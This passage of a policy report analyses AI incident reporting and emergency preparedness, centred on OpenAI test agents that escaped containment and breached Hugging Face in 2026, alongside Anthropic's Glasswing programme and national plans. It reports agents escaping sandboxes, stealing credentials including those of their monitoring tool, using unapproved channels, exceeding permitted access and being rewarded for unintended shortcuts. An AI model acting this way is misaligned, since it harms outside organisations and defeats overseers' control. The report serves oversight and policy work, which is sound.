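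The Commission could get around the exemption in at least two ways. First, people familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The rules require companies to assess risks including loss of control and cyber offence, according to Fortune (2026). Second, an exemption for unreleased models should not protect a released one, and a released model may have taken part in the hacking. OpenAI blamed a combination that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model", which suggests that Sol was already on sale. The company could reply that it was testing Sol with its normal safety filters off and had never sold it in that form.

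*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the exemption is already narrower than researchers think, because people who publish models alongside their papers may fall under the Act. This doesn't settle the present cases, which concern private tests, but it shows that reading the exemption strictly could subject small research groups to duties written for companies like Google.

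The exemption is a serious gap for early warning. Developers test a model's most dangerous abilities before release, when problems are easiest to fix. If testing is exempt, the duty to report may start only after the best time to act has passed.

### Who should be able to read the reports?

The Californian legislature justified secrecy in the law itself on the grounds that publishing a report could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good argument when a report describes an unfixed security flaw. A detailed account of how a model got out of its test environment would help criminals and anyone trying to steal the model's weights. Companies also have legitimate trade secrets, such as how they train and monitor their models.

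Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. An engineer who expects journalists and rival companies to read a report will probably write less, and will be more tempted to decide that an incident fell just below the reporting threshold. Candour matters most for near misses, which SB 53 mostly does not require companies to report. But there is no public evidence yet that confidentiality has led companies to file franker reports in California, or to file any reports at all.

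People and organisations that aren't told about an incident can miss the chance to protect themselves. A company whose passwords a model has stolen can change them only if it knows about the theft. Independent researchers also can't work out how often models escape or whether the safeguards are improving. KQED contrasts this lack of disclosure with California's data-breach law, which requires hacked companies to reveal breaches. That law, however, relies on the hacked company to report, and it may not know the source of the attack. In July, Hugging Face found the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, so for a while Hugging Face could not have told its customers where the attack came from.

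The arguments for secrecy mostly concern technical details, which people at risk rarely need. A developer could tell affected organisations which of their systems its model had entered, what it might have taken and which passwords to replace, and give the full account of the escape only to the emergency office. If even a short notice would reveal an unfixed flaw, the developer could first tell whoever can fix it, then warn everyone else once a fix is ready.

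## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: an alert that did not stop a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. Two weeks earlier, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools had raised an alert about agents working on the same test. On-call staff investigated and decided the test could continue.

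The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and adds that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The breach tested the whole early warning system while doing fairly little damage.

### Two months of signals

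According to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), OpenAI staff first noticed something wrong in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The alert came on 27 June, and on-call staff traced it to agents using the same board. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) adds a third signal, an outage on the board on 5 July that set off a security incident inside the company.

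Most of the dates after the break-in come from Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents probe Hugging Face's site for weaknesses | Nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| Late May | A team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | One OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and the test continues | OpenAI's on-call staff |
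| 5 July | The message board suffers an outage | OpenAI staff handling the incident |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a worried customer | |
| 19 July | Another monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert | OpenAI staff |
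| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents did it | OpenAI and, around this date, Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI accepts responsibility | The public |

OpenAI had about six weeks of lead time from the May sighting and 14 days from the June alert. The district on the Ahr had about five hours between its first email and the time houses in Altenahr flooded. OpenAI could also switch off the hazard, which no river authority can do.

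### Who found out, and when

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and suspected that an autonomous AI agent was behind it. The company went to law enforcement before it knew whose agent it was. Booth writes that it told the local police, while according to *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, a Reuters report on CTech, it told the FBI.

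OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, asking whether the attackers had taken any of its data. It is a little unclear how OpenAI came to realise that its own agent was responsible. Two people told Reuters that it did so only after Hugging Face's announcement, and that staff found clues in the company's logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. According to OpenAI's account in Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company made the connection when it contacted Hugging Face about credentials exposed during its own investigation. The accounts are broadly compatible if the announcement prompted OpenAI to search its logs and the conversation with Hugging Face confirmed that the agent was responsible. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the Reuters report but would not say what they were.

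Sabin reports that on 19 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. OpenAI was still running agents that could get out of their test environment.

OpenAI told Hugging Face at about the same time as it found out itself, and told the public a day later. Nearly all the delay came from OpenAI not knowing. The agents also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and an account on another service that OpenAI has not named. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of accounts reached at four as of 30 July. Neither Sabin nor Forlini says when OpenAI told the accounts' owners. A European official has said that OpenAI informed the Commission before the incident became public, but no law obliged it to warn the companies at risk.

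Outsiders continued to find activity by OpenAI's agents. In September an independent researcher in Germany, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, discovered the probing of 13 May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed part of that episode in August, but the researchers thought the probing went further than the company had described. Two people also told Reuters that OpenAI staff learned of their agents' activity on RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it.

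In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. Sabin does not say whom the two companies warned, or when. Booth describes an earlier case in which an Anthropic researcher, at lunch in a park, received an email from an internal version of the company's Mythos model. That was how Anthropic realised the model had gained unauthorised access.

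### What went wrong in each element

Risk knowledge was better than one might expect. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) explains that expert assessments and standard hacking tests had led the research group Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out an attack like this. OpenAI presumably suspected it too, since it was testing for that ability. It knew less about what would make agents misbehave. Forlini reports that OpenAI's investigation found agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a great deal of time. The investigation also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results in unintended ways. Staff who knew this in June would have had more reason to worry about a long test full of very hard problems.

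Monitoring is harder to grade because it produced usable signals in May and June but failed during the attack, when nothing alerted the researchers running the test. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitors agents on its Codex coding platform, but that models under evaluation run on a separate system that is not monitored by default. Four people familiar with the company's testing told Reuters that it often runs several evaluations at once, which produce too much data for staff to follow live. The monitoring was itself exposed to the hazard. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the agents obtained credentials for the tool that had raised the June alert.

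Inside the company, dissemination means getting a signal from the people who see it to the people who can act on it. One team saw the message board in May, and another traced an alert to it in June. Neither Sabin nor Forlini says whether the second team knew what the first had seen. If it didn't, the on-call staff were judging a repeat offence as though it were the first.

The most serious failure was in the response. On 27 June the alert arrived, people read it and traced its cause, and the test went on. They judged that the activity could continue while the test ran, but neither Sabin's nor Forlini's account gives a reason for that judgement or explains who had the authority to halt a run. The on-call staff evidently could decide that the test need not stop, but they may not have had the authority to stop it. It is harder for a junior engineer to interrupt an expensive test if they must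 first wake a research director than if they can stop it themselves.

These accounts also show no sign of a threshold fixed in advance, like the one behind Saxony's automatic state of emergency. An equivalent rule for a laboratory might be that if a test is confirmed to have accessed the internet when it should have no access, it is paused until a named person restarts it. That rule would have stopped the agents in late May.

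OpenAI was able to halt its agents. The day before it accepted responsibility for the attack, it revealed that it had shut down another internal deployment after realising that the model had escaped its test environment. Stopping the June test would probably have prevented this attack, but only if OpenAI had also properly cleaned up what the agents left behind. On 19 July a model in a separate test used material left by earlier agents to give itself administrator rights, and if the message board had stayed in place after the June test was stopped, later agents might have continued from there.

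### How many alerts were harmless?

In its August report, OpenAI wrote that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This admits only that acting sooner was possible, but press accounts went further. Constantin's headline links the signals to preventing the breach, and Claims Journal reported that OpenAI conceded they "should" have triggered a response.

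Hindsight is a problem here because investigators who work backwards from a break-in will find the signals that led to it but have no reason to list those that led nowhere. Outages are common in computer systems, though the one on 5 July looks ominous in a timeline. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching the probing of 13 May could have prevented the July attack, but neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that the two were connected. It is plausible, but unproven, that noticing the probing would have led OpenAI to tighten its test environments.

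Judging the on-call staff fairly requires knowing how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, which Sabin, Forlini and CTech don't report. The cost-loss rule from the Somali famine shows why this number matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that pausing a test costs OpenAI $100,000 in idle computers and lost time, and that a break-in at another company does $10 million of damage. If pausing would prevent the break-in, it is worth the cost when more than one such alert in 100 would otherwise lead to one. On these figures, the staff were right to carry on if OpenAI gets 500 such alerts for every break-in, but wrong if it gets 20.

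The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth said the attack looked like "a big warning shot" to outsiders, but that OpenAI had been having similar incidents for some time. Models had broken out of test environments before, and the company had always tried to fix the gaps. If most of those escapes did no harm, the people on call in June had some grounds for treating another one as routine. Aid workers reading yet another red map of Somalia were in a similar position. But repeated escapes, even harmless ones, also mean that the containment kept failing, and agents that keep getting out will eventually reach something important.

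Two facts count against the staff's decision even without hindsight. They had already confirmed that agents were using an unapproved channel, so they knew the alert was not a glitch. They also had cheaper options than a full halt. They could have cut the test's connection to the outside, asked the researchers running it what they expected to see, or searched for earlier sightings. If such a step cost $5,000 in the example above and worked as well as a pause, it would be worth taking if as few as one alert in 2,000 led to a break-in, so it would have made sense even if 499 alerts out of 500 were harmless.

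The example counts the damage to other companies in full. OpenAI bears the losses from a pause, while Hugging Face and its customers suffer most of the damage from the break-in, so a company that considered only its own losses would set the threshold for pausing too high.

Outsiders have had little chance to check OpenAI's account of the early signals. The company invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the incident. Three researchers had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, and relied on one of the models involved in the attack to read much of the material. Forlini writes that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, while Jackson and Ford write that the period started on 26 June. Both accounts exclude the May sighting and the week in which OpenAI worked out that it was responsible from the period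 under review.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced that it would monitor its research systems more broadly and consistently, and detect and stop tests that may be unsafe more quickly. Forlini reports that the company now monitors more closely the tools agents use, the actions they take and the reasoning they write out as they work. It is also strengthening the isolation of its test environments. *OpenAI报告警示* (2026), a brief item from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports that the company will automatically call in researchers and security engineers when it detects dangerous or unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI also paused some work on new models and delayed the release of one, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices.

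Better monitoring should shorten the nine days that OpenAI took to discover what its agents had done. Calling in researchers automatically would help with the gap between teams, since the people who understand a test would hear about an alert at the same time as the security staff on duty. A faster way to stop a test is useful once somebody has decided to stop it. On 27 June, though, the staff had an alert and had found its source, but they lacked a reason to treat it as grounds for stopping the test. In describing the changes, Forlini mentions no rule on which signals must stop a test and names nobody who has to make that decision.

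## Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing: warning those who must fix the software

Nobody warned Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents might attack it. Three months earlier, Anthropic had warned software makers about the hacking ability of its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and considered it better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It kept the model off the market and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in widely used software before criminals had a similar tool.

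The protective action here is patching. Maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, write and release a corrected version, or patch, and everyone who uses the software then has to install it. A warning to maintainers therefore protects a hospital only if they release a patch and the hospital installs it.

### Who received the model and the reports

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Much open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse, is maintained by volunteers, who could apply for access through a separate programme.

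In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says they are in more than 15 countries. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

The partners searched their own software. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to its May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), and had to tell the maintainers what it found. It sends them most reports without an outside check, in some cases because they asked for unchecked findings. For the rest, one of six outside security firms first reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and writes the report. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), maintainers receive every report privately and have time to write a patch before Anthropic publishes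 the details. They normally have up to 90 days.

In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a string of characters computed from the details of the flaw. It doesn't reveal those details, but anyone can use it later to check that Anthropic did not alter the finding.

### How well founded was the warning?

To break into a system, a hacker must find a flaw and then exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses these two abilities separately. The research group combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because testers had used an earlier,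 weaker version of Mythos Preview.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, had already used other AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

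Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in this area were fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws mattered. Later figures cast some doubt on that judgement. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic first reports the flaws that look most severe, which explains Claude's high figure but not the maintainers' disagreement.

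The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model too. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a "step up" over earlier models, mainly in simulated multi-step attacks. Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Anthropic was right about exploitation but may have overstated the advance in finding flaws. Exploitation matters more for a hospital that is behind on its updates, because attackers can already look up the flaws in its old software.

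### Nine weeks or five months

Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June, nine weeks after the warning. It passes high-risk requests to a weaker model, according to mythos.one, a website about the models.

The warning's lead time ended with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anyone can download and run. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete attacks and came "without meaningful safeguards". They work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in criticising a rival's free model, but the US government's AI testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Blanco (2026) writes in *GLM-5.3* that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Its weights had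 been public for more than a month by 6 October, so software makers had about five months before anyone could download a comparable model, rather than the seven months implied by Epoch AI's central estimate of the trend.

Five months may be less generous than the average patch time suggests. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it leaves out the slow ones. It is also a poor guide to what happens when hundreds of reports arrive at once.

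### Thousands of reports and hundreds of patches

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its open-source findings, and the security mailing list Openwall (2026) recorded the totals from May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
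| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and patched about 23 flaws a week. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

The totals make the response look somewhat worse than it was. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 flaws rated serious (14%) but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%), so they were fixing the worst first. About 63% of the reports sent by November had not gone through the outside check, so some are probably wrong. Others describe flaws too minor to fix, and Anthropic misses some unannounced patches. Still, several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

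Companies with paid staff move faster. Business customers used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, but Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders cannot see what firms such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Mozilla is a partial exception, since Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview.

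Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, published a harsher verdict in November. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and calls that "a staggering failure". The 217 come from Anthropic's list of individual findings, whereas Anthropic's headline total is 629. Garrity had noticed a similar gap in September, when the figures were 202 and 421. Cornelißen thinks part of the criticism misreads the data, but Anthropic could have prevented the confusion by publishing consistent figures.

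VulnCheck has better evidence about unchecked reports. By October, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic therefore launched a free scanning service that sends unreviewed reports to projects that join. Curl has published 34 of these reports. Its maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as minor ones and had yet to assess nine. By contrast, Anthropic's outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked. New flaws are unusually hard to find in curl, so other projects may get better results. But the service shifts work from paid reviewers to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

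From January 2027 maintainers will also have less time to fix flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic argues that if one model can find a flaw, another probably will too, so three months of secrecy no longer protects users. Two findings give this some support. VulnCheck counted about 1,650 findings marked as duplicates, and Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. Anthropic accepts that the change may put more pressure on maintainers and says it will include a suggested patch where it can, which maintainers who couldn't fix flaws in 90 days will need.

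### Who installs the patches?

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, and cautions that this does not mean users have widely installed it. VulnCheck doesn't count installations either, so neither set of figures shows how far hospitals, local governments and small firms lag behind in installing fixes.

The flaws on Anthropic's list include one in DHIS2, software that health ministries in many poorer countries use to track disease and vaccination, and one in Ghost, which people use to run blogs and newsletters. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and one of those was the Ghost flaw. A two-person magazine that set up its website years ago may never see announcements of such flaws, whereas a bank employs people to watch for them.

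Some organisations can't install a patch quickly even when they know about it. Anthropic exempts hard-to-update software, such as that in critical infrastructure, from its fixed deadlines. It has also brought in 11 firms to help defend industrial systems (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*).

A patch can increase the danger for people who don't install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. Google reported in November that hackers were using AI to do this (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press). Glasswing's patches therefore protect people who update promptly but may leave slower users worse off than if nobody had found the flaws.

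Anthropic's May report also recommends measures that don't depend on any particular patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs. These measures are sensible, but a small clinic needs staff time to carry them out, much as families in Bangladesh needed cash to act on a flood warning.

### When the patch causes the outage

Hurried patching can also do damage. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. The Federal Aviation Administration outage stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such halt in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence linking the outages to one another or to a cyberattack. In a separate incident, hackers breached an unclassified CIA system.

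The NSA's outage is the one with a reported connection to AI. In October, AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, and there were urgent calls to update it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did not come back up after patching and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that the network went down during scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts can be true if the maintenance consisted of installing patches. None of this shows that Glasswing caused an outage.

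More testing would prevent some of these failures, but not all. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage, which it traced partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. If months of use did not reveal the defect, another week of laboratory testing might not have either.

Testing also gives attackers more time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital can install a patch today with a 2% chance of an outage costing $500,000, or test it for a week and cut the chance to 0.5%. Testing saves $7,500 on average. If a break-in would cost $5 million, testing is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during that week is below 0.15%. AI that quickly turns patches into attacks raises that chance. The hospital may then do better to install the patch at once, even though an outage is more likely. It can limit the damage from an outage by patching a few unimportant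 machines first.

### A head start for the best defended

People disagreed early on about the selective warning. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in a post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The argument for it is that a flaw in Windows or Linux puts billions of people at risk, and a few companies and projects can fix it for all of them. A hospital doesn't need Mythos Preview if Microsoft uses the model to fix Windows and sends out an update. Publishing the flaws would also have revealed them to attackers.

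Critics object to who was left out of the programme and how little outsiders could check. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from an AI policy think tank, describes a programme limited to "a few major technology companies". These firms already had some of the best security teams in the world. A local government that relied on custom-built software got a general warning in April, but it didn't get access to the model or a list of the flaws in its software, and no partner was going to fix them. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to take its word for the rest (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

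It is hard to tell how much harm the head start prevented. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. Defenders may have used their five months well, or the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic feared, which is closer to Lambert's view. Attackers also rarely reveal which model they used, and a month is a short time for evidence to emerge.

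Anthropic was probably right to keep the model from the general public in April, because general access would have helped attackers at least as much as clinics and town halls. Its division of money is harder to defend. It offered up to $100 million in credits for a model used mainly to find flaws, and $4 million to open-source groups, but there turned out to be too few people to check and fix what the model found. Even if all of the $4 million had been split evenly among the 680 projects with reported flaws, each would have received less than $6,000, enough to pay a programmer for perhaps a few weeks.

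## Government plans for AI emergencies

Project Glasswing warned people who could fix the software themselves, but other AI hazards would need a government to act. If AI agents escaped from a company's laboratory and began to disable hospital computers, somebody would have to make the company stop them, tell other hospitals what to disconnect and tell patients where to go. Britain, the United States and China have begun to think about such emergencies. A usable plan has to specify who decides, what triggers a response, what powers the decision-makers have and what the public should do.

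### Britain's announcements of October 2026

On 12 October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, gave a speech and made a written statement to Parliament. The statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), describes both work already under way and work the government was only considering.

| Measure | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Under way |
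| Officials use AI to find flaws in government systems | Two pilots run, extension announced |
| A plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm | Officials are drafting it |
| New legal powers over AI incidents | In a bill before Parliament |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Promised "soon" |

The search for flaws is the closest of these to a working response capacity. The two pilots found and dealt with 1,352 flaws in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. According to the minister's speech, as reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), a central monitoring service has also helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. That is impressive compared with the growing backlog of Glasswing reports, but central departments have staff for this work, and the figures don't show how fast a hospital or a town council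 could do the same.

The plan for incidents involving AI agents is at a much earlier stage. The statement begins by promising a "specialist capability" to respond to them, but the detailed passage says only that the government is "developing our plans". The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport are working on these plans. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) gives a good reason for a separate plan: such an incident could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle.

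It isn't clear who would be in charge. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, published the plans. Narayan has a seat at the cabinet table and shares the lead on protecting government systems with the cyber minister and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, who also runs a wider programme against cyberattacks. An AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister. Like Valencia's emergency committee, this group includes many senior people. All of them have a reasonable claim to be involved, but the statement doesn't name the person who would make decisions during an attack.

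AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, and its tests are Britain's best chance of an early warning. But it needs the cooperation of AI companies and the US government. Muncaster reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models, and Narayan told Parliament that restoring AISI's access had taken weeks of work with the companies and the US government. Because this access depends on another government's goodwill, Britain could lose it again when it most needs it.

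In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan says that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. Britain has nearly the opposite problem with AI, because it has the inspectors but has not finished the law.

### What the British bill would add

The new powers are meant to come through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. On 12 October the government was still "considering" how to use the bill for AI, including how companies might identify and report near misses. A week later it tabled an amendment to help officials understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government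 would then have to consult industry and pass secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an act.

In the critical commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) writes that a new clause in the amendment would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. On paper, this would make AISI less dependent on companies' goodwill, but it would be difficult to enforce against an American company that refused.

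The bill would also expand technology providers' duty to tell their customers about significant incidents, as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains. This duty is closer to a public warning than anything in the Californian, European or New York laws on AI incidents, but it may not cover non-customers attacked by a company's model. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament on 28 November.

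Reporting rules only help if somebody notices the incident. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to detect and disclose, and argued that live monitoring of agents must accompany reporting. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and so has a commercial interest in this argument, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

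Narayan's statement says that government must be able to "support those affected" by an incident, but it doesn't say what a patient, a bank customer or a small business should do. In December the Institute for Government, a think tank, was still setting out the preparations Britain needed to make, in *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026).

### A weekly council for the United States

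Jen Easterly ran the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American government's civilian cyber defence agency, from 2021 to 2025. In August 2026 she proposed an early warning mechanism for AI in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). She compares the evidence now coming out of AI laboratories with the pieces of evidence that American agencies held but did not put together before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Her examples include the Hugging Face intrusion and an Anthropic agent that tried to plant malicious code in open-source software and used invented identities to trick a person into running it.

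Easterly wants the federal government to convene a weekly AI risks council. Technical leaders from the AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities, including those of Chinese models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of these signals is, and what the government should do now if it were true. A classified assessment would then go to one senior White House official, who could order more government testing, convene an emergency response and raise the gravest risks with the president.

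The best part of the proposal is that it makes a single official accountable. Donors to Somalia could share the blame for acting late, but a named official would find it harder to forward a bulletin and do nothing more.

The events of summer 2026 give a rough test of weekly council meetings. A council would have met about twice between OpenAI's June alert and the break-in at Hugging Face, or about six times counting from the first sighting in May. That would have been enough time to ask hard questions if OpenAI had told the council about an alert its own staff considered tolerable. The attack could have started and finished between two meetings. A council might therefore be good at spotting slow signals, but someone would also have to be on call between meetings, including at night.

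Easterly sets no trigger in advance and would rely on the council's judgement, which is reasonable for signals nobody has seen before. But people who meet every week to imagine the most dangerous plausible explanation will find one every week, and the official may grow used to them, as donors grew used to red maps of Somalia. Easterly partly guards against this by requiring each assessment to include the evidence against each scenario. Her historical examples (September 11, the Challenger space shuttle, the 2008 financial crisis and Fukushima) are all cases where warnings came true, so they can't show how often such a council would be wrong.

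The new council's membership is also too narrow. At CISA, Easterly built the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a forum where technology companies and officials shared threat information with infrastructure operators. Her description of the new council mentions only AI companies and security officials. That would exclude hospitals, water companies and firms like Hugging Face, even though they would have to act on a warning.

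### What Washington can already do

Easterly argues that the government could set up the council without a new agency or a new law. Federal bodies can already bring companies together, exchange secret information and plan joint defences, and the government's AI testing centre can examine models, as it did with GLM-5.3. These powers mostly let the government learn about a danger and persuade others to act. Easterly's list of powers for the White House official doesn't include stopping a company's test or withdrawing a model. Older emergency laws might allow either, but leaving lawyers to work this out during an attack would be a bad idea.

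Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) wrote scenarios in *AI Emergency Preparedness* and asked at each stage how the federal government would find out about the danger and what it could do. In the first scenario, a company uses AI to speed up its research tenfold. Tests suggest that the system is getting close to being able to reliably deceive the scientists overseeing it, and that it may soon be able to hack its way out. The company uses it internally anyway because it fears that a less careful competitor will get ahead. Some employees are alarmed but don't know which part of the government to contact.

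The paper makes ten recommendations. Three would help the government learn of a danger: regular interviews with company staff, a hotline staffed by people trained in AI emergencies, and inspectors stationed inside companies, as in nuclear safety. Four concern the response: a dedicated emergency unit, written plans with triggers, regular drills, and a clearer division of work between agencies. The paper also recommends more expertise, better protection of model weights, and cooperation with other countries.

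Little of this seems to have become federal practice. Two years later, Easterly was still asking for regular contact with the companies, a standing assessment of the danger and one person responsible for the response. These requests overlap with at least three of the ten. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law that could have made the rest binding. California's protection for employees and its reporting portal are some of the closest matches, though a portal is a poor substitute for an expert who can be reached by phone. Cooperation with other countries declined for a while, when the US government kept foreign testers away from American models.

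### China's four phases

China has gone further than the United States in making AI part of ordinary emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor and prevent. The US National Preparedness Report didn't mention AI risk in 2024, according to Wasil and colleagues.

China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026; first appeared November 2025) suggests how to apply each phase to catastrophic AI risk.

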